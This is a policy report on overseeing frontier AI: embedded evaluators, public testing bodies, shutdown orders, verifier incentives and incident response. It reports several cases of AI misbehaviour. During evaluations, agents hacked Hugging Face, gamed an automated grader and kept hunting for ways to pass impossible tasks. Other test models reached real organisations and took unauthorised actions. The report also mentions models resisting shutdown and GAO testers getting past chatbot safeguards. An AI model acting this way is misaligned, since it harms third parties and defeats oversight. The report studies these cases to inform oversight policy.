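OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In its October 9 statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, including continued work with outside researchers, and was still committed to embedding assessors. METR declined to comment.

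These statements do not establish who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons it could not publish, and a company has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets. But its remaining employees may now be unsure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and would then probably say less. A written list of what they may discuss would help, as would the private staff interviews METR proposed in October. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

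### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story.

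The free access that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, roughly what Brundage and colleagues think an entire AAL-1 audit would cost. This is less of a temptation than a fee, because METR could not have done the work without the access and cannot spend tokens on salaries. Still, being funded by donations does not make an evaluator independent of the companies it studies if only they can supply the material it needs.

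Donors can also lose interest or have causes of their own, and there may not be enough of them to pay for continuous assessment of every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want the money for AAL-3 audits to come from someone other than the audited company. A levy or a public budget would be a steadier source than charity.

### What an embedded evaluator gains and risks

METR's study of Anthropic's progress gives some idea of what deep access can achieve, although it began before the pledges and a co-founder of Anthropic describes it as separate from them. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined unpublished data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. By comparison, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

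The access revealed information unavailable to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that these models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

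Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the redacted evidence. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a faster race might increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions mean that the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic on these points.

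An evaluator that people have to trust needs to be especially independent, and working inside a company makes that harder. Capture can happen without bribery, because an evaluator who shares an office with a company's researchers may come to like them, adopt their assumptions, hope for a job there, or soften a finding to keep the access. Some invented numbers illustrate how much capture it would take to cancel the benefit of discovering more problems from inside. Suppose that an outside evaluator discovers 50% of serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the public hears about 47.5%. If an embedded evaluator discovers 80%, it would have to withhold more than 40% of its discoveries before the public heard about fewer problems than it would from the outside evaluator.

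By that measure, embedding is worthwhile unless capture is severe. But the calculation leaves out that a captured evaluator may stop looking for problems as well as stop reporting them, and that its silence can do extra harm because people take it as approval.

METR's record at Anthropic is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. But this is only one relationship, and Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to welcome a respected critic. A company with less to gain from openness might have ended the arrangement.

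Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is who controls the arrangement. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can give the bank orders. METR has to ask Anthropic for access and can't give it orders, only publish what it finds.

### Public evaluators and their political masters

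Public evaluators don't need fees or donations from the industry, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues still want private bodies to do most of the evaluation, under public supervision. Like Hadfield and Clark, they doubt that governments can keep up with the technology. They also argue that private evaluation keeps a single institution from controlling all of AI oversight, and CAISI's recent history supports this argument.

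In November 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the two institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They disclosed that the model completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks and that testers could get answers its safeguards should have blocked. So a public evaluator could publish unwelcome results even though the developer gave it access voluntarily.

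By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its findings, and the Associated Press had reported that the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried the story under a headline about concerns over the centre's independence, and describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The account comes from the Associated Press's sources and does not show that anyone changed a finding.

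An informal reporting line could still affect the work. An official who hears about a bad result early may ask for another round of testing, suggest a milder interpretation or delay publication until after the launch. None of this requires a written order that Congress or a journalist could later obtain. Private evaluators face similar pressure from developers, but METR's agreement with Anthropic at least lets METR disclose that information is missing. A law could give CAISSI's staff the same right and set a deadline for publishing a summary of every evaluation.

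### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the White House doesn't control its findings. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that they randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an explosive attack meant to kill many people and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing, and they judged the plans they assembled to be largely viable.

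The GAO did this without the developers' permission or help. It also tested the systems customers used, with all their safeguards in place, so no company could prepare a special version for the investigators. A developer's published account of its safeguards would not have provided the same evidence.

The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots, so the results don't show how much the chatbots would have helped someone less knowledgeable. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, and noted that ChatGPT had refused many requests. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that could be used in an attack. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there had been too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the four products.

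Even a few trials can prove that a safeguard can fail, because getting past it once is enough. If the investigators had failed, the trials would have been poor evidence of safety, since someone more skilled or patient might have succeeded. Covert tests are therefore better at exposing false assurances than at providing reliable ones. They also miss unreleased models, and they can be slow. The GAO finished its report on October 16 and released it on November 18, about five months after the end of spring. The companies could have changed both the models and the safeguards by then.

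### The parts that an outside body can take over

Running agreed tests meets both the interdependence and the contractibility criteria. The evaluator needs a fixed version of the model and enough computing power, usually for days or weeks. The buyer can specify the number of attempts and have another team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating the developer's own tests meets both criteria for the same reasons. Covert testing of public products depends even less on the developer, though somebody still has to tell the developer privately what to fix.

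Publishing passes the interdependence test if the developer and evaluator settle the terms before the work begins. Their contract can set a publication date, define what the developer may redact, and allow the evaluator to say what is missing. If the developer has to approve the report, publishing fails the test, because unwelcome findings may never reach anyone who could act on them.

Designing new tests is only partly suited to contracting out. An outside specialist can do it if the developer shares details of its safeguards and recent incidents. But a buyer can't specify a test that nobody has thought of, or easily notice that one is missing. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed budget suits this kind of work better than a price per test.

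Interpretation is hard to contract for because there is no known correct answer to check it against. If competent analysts can get 1.1 or 2.9 from the same data, a government that buys one opinion needs its own experts to question it. Access fails the interdependence test as long as it is voluntary, because a developer can withdraw it after an unfavourable report and the evaluator can't get it anywhere else. The rest of the work is secure only if the evaluator has a legal right to access or a binding long-term agreement.

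Neither the developer nor a contractor should choose the thresholds. Experts can advise on what is measurable, but deciding how much risk the public should bear is not a task that a buyer can specify and then check. An evaluator that also set the threshold could determine the result before testing anything. Anthropic wrote its own early-warning threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it. METR thought they might have, and it could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

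## Licensing decisions and emergency orders

METR needed no official power to publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but stopping a model or permitting its release requires such power. Whoever decides has to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, and cannot do so from test results alone.

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacists and patients followed strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Although nobody had found the drug to be safer, the FDA judged that the benefit outweighed the risk for these patients under these rules.

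The decision also binds people who never agreed to it. A refusal can cost a developer billions of dollars and deprive its customers of a useful product, while an approval can expose bystanders to dangers they don't know about. Courts therefore expect the decision-maker to have legal authority, give reasons and allow an appeal.

A government can require a licence before a model is released or issue an emergency order to stop it afterwards. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for permission, so a slow agency keeps the model off the market. If the government relies on emergency orders instead, the model keeps running until officials show why it should stop. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on emergency orders. A large developer would have to file a yearly disclosure statement before it could build or run frontier models, but the bill gives officials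 no power to reject a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous.

### Three ways to decide

In the United States, one public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the evidence for a new drug and decides whether to approve it. The manufacturer runs the clinical trials, and FDA staff examine the results, often reanalysing the data themselves. After a 60-day check that a standard application is complete, the agency aims to decide within ten months. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

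The FDA takes advice from outside experts but makes the final decision itself. In November 2020 a panel of experts voted overwhelmingly that the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was inadequate. The agency approved the drug the following June anyway, and three panel members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency for working unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. The FDA was clearly responsible for the decision, but that did not make it independent.

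Licensing AI models the way the FDA approves drugs would take far more staff than CAISI has. The FDA's drug centre employs thousands of people, and the drugs they review do not change after the trials, whereas developers often modify a model after testing it.

In the EU, private organizations called notified bodies certify risky medical devices, which includes judging whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks. National authorities monitor these bodies and can take a dangerous device off the market even if it is certified. For some high-risk implants, the notified body must consult a panel of experts appointed by the EU and justify any departure from their advice. The EU tightened its rules after the PIP breast implant scandal, but then had too few notified bodies to recertify existing devices in time. In 2023 it extended the deadlines, in some cases to 2028, to avoid device shortages.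 A government that makes private certification compulsory may have to relax its rules when certifiers cannot keep up.

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own staff do much of the certifying. The law lets the FAA authorise private individuals to examine an aircraft and to issue the certificate. Boeing pays a unit of its own employees to approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can withdraw this authority at any time for any reason.

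| | FDA, drugs | EU notified bodies, devices | FAA delegation, aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | Agency staff | A private body | Manufacturer's staff, with FAA staff for the parts the agency keeps |
| Who gives permission | The agency | The private body | The FAA for the whole design, manufacturer's staff for many parts of it |
| Who pays the examiners | Taxpayers and the industry, through fees | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, for its own staff |
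| Who can stop a product in use | The government | National authorities; the private body can also withdraw its certificate | The FAA |

In all three arrangements, a public authority can stop a product that is already in use. Under American drug law, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard, but must then offer a quick hearing. The secretary may not delegate this power. In 1977, the secretary used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

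### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. In both accidents a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots raised it.

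During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes. Key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they had not known.

Official investigations gave delegation different amounts of weight:

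- Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) listed nine contributing factors. Most concerned Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the dependence on one sensor, missing information about MCAS, and mistakes in maintenance and by the crew.
- An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees working on the FAA's behalf.
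- A committee appointed by the Transportation Department (2020) defended delegation as a sound system and recommended improving it.
- The House Transportation Committee (2020) treated the conflict of interest of Boeing's delegated staff as one of five main themes, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded had perceived undue pressure.
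- Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA staff they deceived were deciding how much training airline pilots would need.

None of them calculated how much of the failure was due to delegation. The evidence suggests that delegation made the design errors harder to catch, because the FAA depended on people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved quickly. But the FAA had kept the decision on pilot training for itself, and got that wrong too, because Boeing hid information from it.

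The FAA had also kept the power to ground aircraft, but it did not use it in time to prevent the second crash. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and later than many other countries.

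Congress kept delegation but restricted it in a law of December 2020. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. No agency had delegated to OpenAI the power to release GPT-5.6, so no agency could take that power back.

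### What the law allows a private body to decide

American courts let Congress use private bodies if a public body stays in charge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed most of the coal industry to set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

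The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company estimates how much the fund needs. Six of the nine justices upheld the arrangement, partly because the company only advises and the FCC decides. They did so even though the FCC's rules treat the estimates as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

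The law on private enforcement is less settled. FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled preliminarily that FINRA probably could not do so before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the case, since expulsion could destroy the firm before any official looked at it. Appeals courts also disagreed about whether a private authority could enforce safety rules in horse racing under federal supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent those cases back for reconsideration without deciding the question.

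An IVO could therefore probably recommend that the government halt a model. If the IVO issued the order itself and it took effect before a government official reviewed it, the developer could make much the same argument as Alpine.

A separate US law requires federal employees to perform "inherently governmental" functions, meaning those so closely tied to the public interest that they cannot be contracted out. White House guidance from 2011 includes approving licences among them. A contractor may collect evidence and make recommendations, but the agency must keep enough capable staff to make its own decision. The rule would restrict what the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use could do. It would not directly apply to an IVO hired by a developer. Congress can also make exceptions, as it did for aircraft.

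The EU's limit comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about private bodies that managed a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The Court of Justice ruled that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, because delegating wide discretion would move responsibility for policy to someone else. The Court was more flexible in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in emergencies. But that regulator is a public body, and the law specified when it could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last.

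Under *Meroni*, the European Commission could rely on an IVO's tests but could not let the IVO decide how much risk Europeans should accept. *Meroni* does not directly restrict notified bodies, which get their role from EU legislation and national authorities.

The table estimates what each doctrine would allow. No court has ruled on an IVO for AI.

| What the IVO would do | US limits on private power | US contracting rule, if the government hires the IVO | *Meroni*, if the Commission delegates |
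|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model and report | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recommend a halt | Allowed | Allowed if officials can judge the advice | Allowed |
| Certify against precise criteria | Probably allowed if an agency can review the result | An official would have to give the approval | Probably allowed under supervision |
| Decide what risk is acceptable | Doubtful unless an official can overrule it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
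| Order a halt | Probably not before an official reviews it | Not allowed | Probably not |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act keeps within these limits by letting the IVO raise the alarm and a public official decide. The bill was still in committee in September, when its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The procedure would work as follows:

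1. Referral. An IVO concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and imminent if it is "present or impending". The IVO must tell the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The secretary can also act without a referral.
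2. Provisional order. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. Hearing. The developer has ten days to ask for one. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
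4. Final order. This needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The secretary has to lift an order early if the danger has passed.
5. Court review. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

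An order can cover training and internal use as well as public release. It can also be narrow, blocking certain users or requiring a particular safeguard. It normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly changing the model. The penalty for breaking an order could be $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

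The government's deadlines are tight. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the secretary has until day 40 to decide, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. That leaves five days to issue a final order. If the hearing ran a week late, the provisional order would lapse first. The secretary could not then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order to be in force, and could issue another provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A developer might therefore get its model back by delaying its own hearing.

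Provisional orders are also harsh on the developer because no court can review one until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose its main product for 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and if the order lapsed, the company would apparently never get an ordinary court review.

The whole procedure is also slow compared with some AI incidents. An IVO may take up to 72 hours to send a referral, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator access in less time than that. An emergency order is more useful against a continuing danger, such as a model that keeps escaping from its test environment, than against an attack already under way.

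Before a risk becomes imminent, officials have few options. The section on IVOs includes no penalty for a developer that does not follow an IVO's recommendations. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give the government more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early. Without them, officials might have to choose between doing nothing and calling a risk imminent before they are sure it is.

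### California's proposed shutdown power

California has gradually moved towards a shutdown power. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could. The report that the Governor published in November 2026 recommends requiring developers to be able to shut down a model and letting the state order a shutdown.

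According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of an AI model, to issue an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. An investigation would follow. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

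*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that California would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. Developers would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would test the plans regularly, partly to see whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

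The report also acknowledges that models already running on other people's servers would be hard to disable. An order to a developer has little effect on copies the developer no longer controls, so the power is most useful before a model's weights leave the company.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that Anthropic proposed a slower alternative in a letter to Newsom. Independent evaluators would report to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model. Anthropic agreed that every leading company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It also suggested smaller steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. OpenAI supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

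| | FRONTIER Act | California's report | Anthropic's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| What triggers it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm |
| Can the halt come before a court hears the case? | Yes | Yes, but the developer can seek a temporary injunction | No |
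| What it can stop | Training, release or internal use, in whole or part | The model, by the least restrictive measure | Release, internal use or further work |

Asking a court first protects the developer best, but a judge who knows little about AI would have to act quickly on disputed technical evidence. California's version can be as fast as the federal one and lets a court review the order sooner. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, California might still be able to create the power to order shutdowns, because the bill blocks new state rules on transparency, outside verification and incident reporting but doesn't mention shutdown orders. State officials would then have to rely more on federal information to know when to use that power.

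### A verifier that could halt its own client

Under the FRONTIER Act, the person best placed to warn the secretary works for an IVO that the developer chose and pays. The section on IVOs does not stop the developer from switching to another IVO after a referral. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were already "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

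An IVO could have a large financial incentive to stay quiet about a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a client is worth $10 million in future profit to the IVO, and a referral has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. Referring the model then costs the IVO $5 million on average. Suppose also that if the IVO stays quiet, there is a 2% chance that a disaster follows, officials discover what it knew, and it loses a licence worth $60 million. Staying quiet then costs it $1.2 million on average. Many evaluators would report the danger anyway, but a safety system should not depend on that.

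If an IVO had only a 5% chance of losing its client because of a referral, the referral would cost it $0.5 million on average, and reporting would become the cheaper choice. Several measures could lower the risk to that level. California's report suggests that officials could assign evaluators to developers, and Anthropic's letter proposes paying auditors from a state-run fund. A law could also bar a developer from replacing its IVO for a year after a referral unless the regulator consents.

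An IVO could also avoid the duty by never reaching a formal conclusion, because the 72 hours start only when it "determines" that the risk is imminent. The same bill sets a stricter rule for developers, who must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. Applying that standard to IVOs would make it harder for them to delay a referral by ordering more tests.

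The secretary's judgement is another weakness in the process. A referral puts pressure on the secretary to act, since ignoring one before a catastrophe would look terrible. If the Commerce Department cannot assess the evidence itself, it may approve every referral and so delegate the decision in practice. Or the secretary may ignore a sound referral for political reasons. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office licenses the IVOs, but does not need that official's agreement. Congress would learn of any order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about referrals that do not lead to an order. Reporting those to Congress confidentially would make them harder to conceal.

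### Who pays for a wrong referral or a missed one

If an IVO misses a danger and a catastrophe follows, the bill makes the IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits. The one exception is wilful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of that.

The bill does not say what happens if an IVO raises a false alarm. Suppose the secretary halts a model for 45 days, the developer loses $2 billion in sales, and the IVO turns out to have misread a test. The immunity covers losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and none has here, so the developer could argue that the immunity does not apply and sue for negligence or breach of contract. The IVO would answer that the law required the referral and that the secretary made the decision. It might well win, but the cost of defending the case could bankrupt a small organisation. The developer would also have trouble recovering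 its losses from the government, which is generally immune from claims over officials' policy judgements.

So an IVO faces more legal risk from wrongly warning the government than from failing to warn it. For catastrophic risks this should be reversed, since a few weeks' lost sales are usually a much smaller harm than a catastrophe that the IVO failed to warn about. American law on child abuse offers a better model. Every state protects people such as doctors and teachers from liability when they report suspected abuse in good faith, and nearly all penalise those who knowingly fail to report it. Congress could likewise protect an IVO that makes a referral in good faith and fine one that knowingly withholds a referral, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

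## Incident reporting, investigation and response

An IVO makes a referral to warn officials before a model does serious harm. Once the harm has started, the response has six parts: detection, notification, containment, investigation, repair, and feedback to the people who write standards and tests. Detection and containment must happen within minutes or hours, while the other parts can usually take longer.

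| Part | What the developer has | What an outsider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Live logs of what its systems are doing | The victim's view of the attack |
| Notification | Knowledge of which model did what, and to whom | A way to warn others at risk |
| Containment | Control of the running system | Authority, if the developer refuses to act |
| Investigation | Logs, staff and the model itself | Freedom to blame the developer or the government |
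| Repair | The ability to retrain the model and rebuild the systems around it | A test of whether the repair works |
| Return of lessons | A detailed account of one failure | Comparison with other companies' failures |

### The first hours

On July 19, 2026, a security alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems. An outside monitoring firm would probably have taken longer, because it would have had to find someone at OpenAI who knew what the runs were and how to stop them.

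OpenAI has since set itself tighter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It did not run this kind of monitoring on the evaluations in question. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques while studying this incident.

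Even so, an outsider noticed the attack first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted detection picked up the intrusion, and that the company then hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

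Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had logs that would have shown who was responsible but had not connected them to the attack. A public office could have helped without access to OpenAI's systems. If Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to that office, and the office had asked all frontier developers to check their logs, OpenAI might have found the agents some days earlier.

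### When the evaluation causes the incident

The Hugging Face break-in happened because OpenAI was testing its models. Developers often run such tests without the safeguards that customers get, because they want to find out the most a model can do. The test's design also contributed, because it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

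OpenAI ran that evaluation itself. In a separate group of incidents, the developers were using Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that models had to break into the systems of fictional companies. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models reached three real organisations and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

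Anthropic's response went as follows:

- April: the earliest of the incidents takes place, and nobody notices.
- July 23: Anthropic starts to review its own tests, finds signs of internet access, and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
- July 24: it identifies all three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.
- July 27: it notifies Irregular and contacts the victims. The two it manages to reach had not noticed anything.

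Anthropic acted quickly once it began investigating, but it investigated only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure two days earlier. Without that disclosure, the victims might still not know what happened.

"No internet access" is easy to write down, and anyone can check it by trying to connect from the test machine. This failure therefore differs from the kind of contract failure Hart and colleagues had in mind, where the buyer cannot specify what it wants. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked more carefully and watched the logs as the tests ran. Each seems to have relied on the other to ensure that there was no internet access, without verifying it.

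Meta and OpenAI also reported that their models had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, which Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) calls a startup that the top AI labs trusted. Three competing developers therefore shared a weak point, an example of a common-cause failure.

Irregular disclosed much less than its clients did. It would not tell reporters whether the problem had affected other customers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In its later post-mortem, Irregular gave no total and argued that cases with the same cause were "not materially separate incidents". Computer scientist Alan Woodward replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also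 complained that the post had no dates or criteria by which outsiders could verify the promised improvements. Confidentiality agreements may have limited what Irregular could publish. If so, the agreements are a problem, because only the contractor can see what went wrong across all its clients.

A public evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, also had an incident. It had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, and the model then took unauthorised actions involving real people and a real software project. The institute named the models, published how many incidents there were and when it had detected them, and promised an independent review. It told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified those affected. The institute showed that an evaluator can publish this much, although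 one good disclosure and one poor one don't prove that public bodies are more open than private ones.

### Who has to tell whom

When a contractor's mistake lets a developer's model attack a third company, the developer and the contractor can each expect the other to report it. Anthropic contacted the victims in the cases it found. The Record reported that neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had told any regulators.

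Governments can also be notified late. Another of the 2026 incidents was a breach of the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which Australia learned about only after a delay. The portal's operators cannot fix a weakness or warn patients until they know about it, so late notification leaves victims at risk for longer.

California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, but this duty doesn't apply to a testing contractor that trains no frontier models itself. The law also creates no general duty to tell the victim or a foreign government, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this.

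The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators from just before the bill passed, lists four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does, materialises and causes harm.
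- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody has reported that the Hugging Face break-in killed or injured anyone or did $1 billion in damage. Only the last category, which covers deception by a model, might apply, and OpenAI could dispute that. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the agents had tried to mislead the automated grader but found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The best-known AI incident of 2026 may therefore not have been reportable under SB 53, California's main AI safety law. Earlier drafts of the law were broader, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that had caused actual harm.

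### Fifteen days or 48 hours

California's November 2026 expert report recommends that companies disclose more incidents and do so within 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The table compares the 48-hour deadline with the present deadlines in California, the FRONTIER Act and the rules for American air accidents.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
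| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| California's November report | 48 hours | Presumably discovery, as now |
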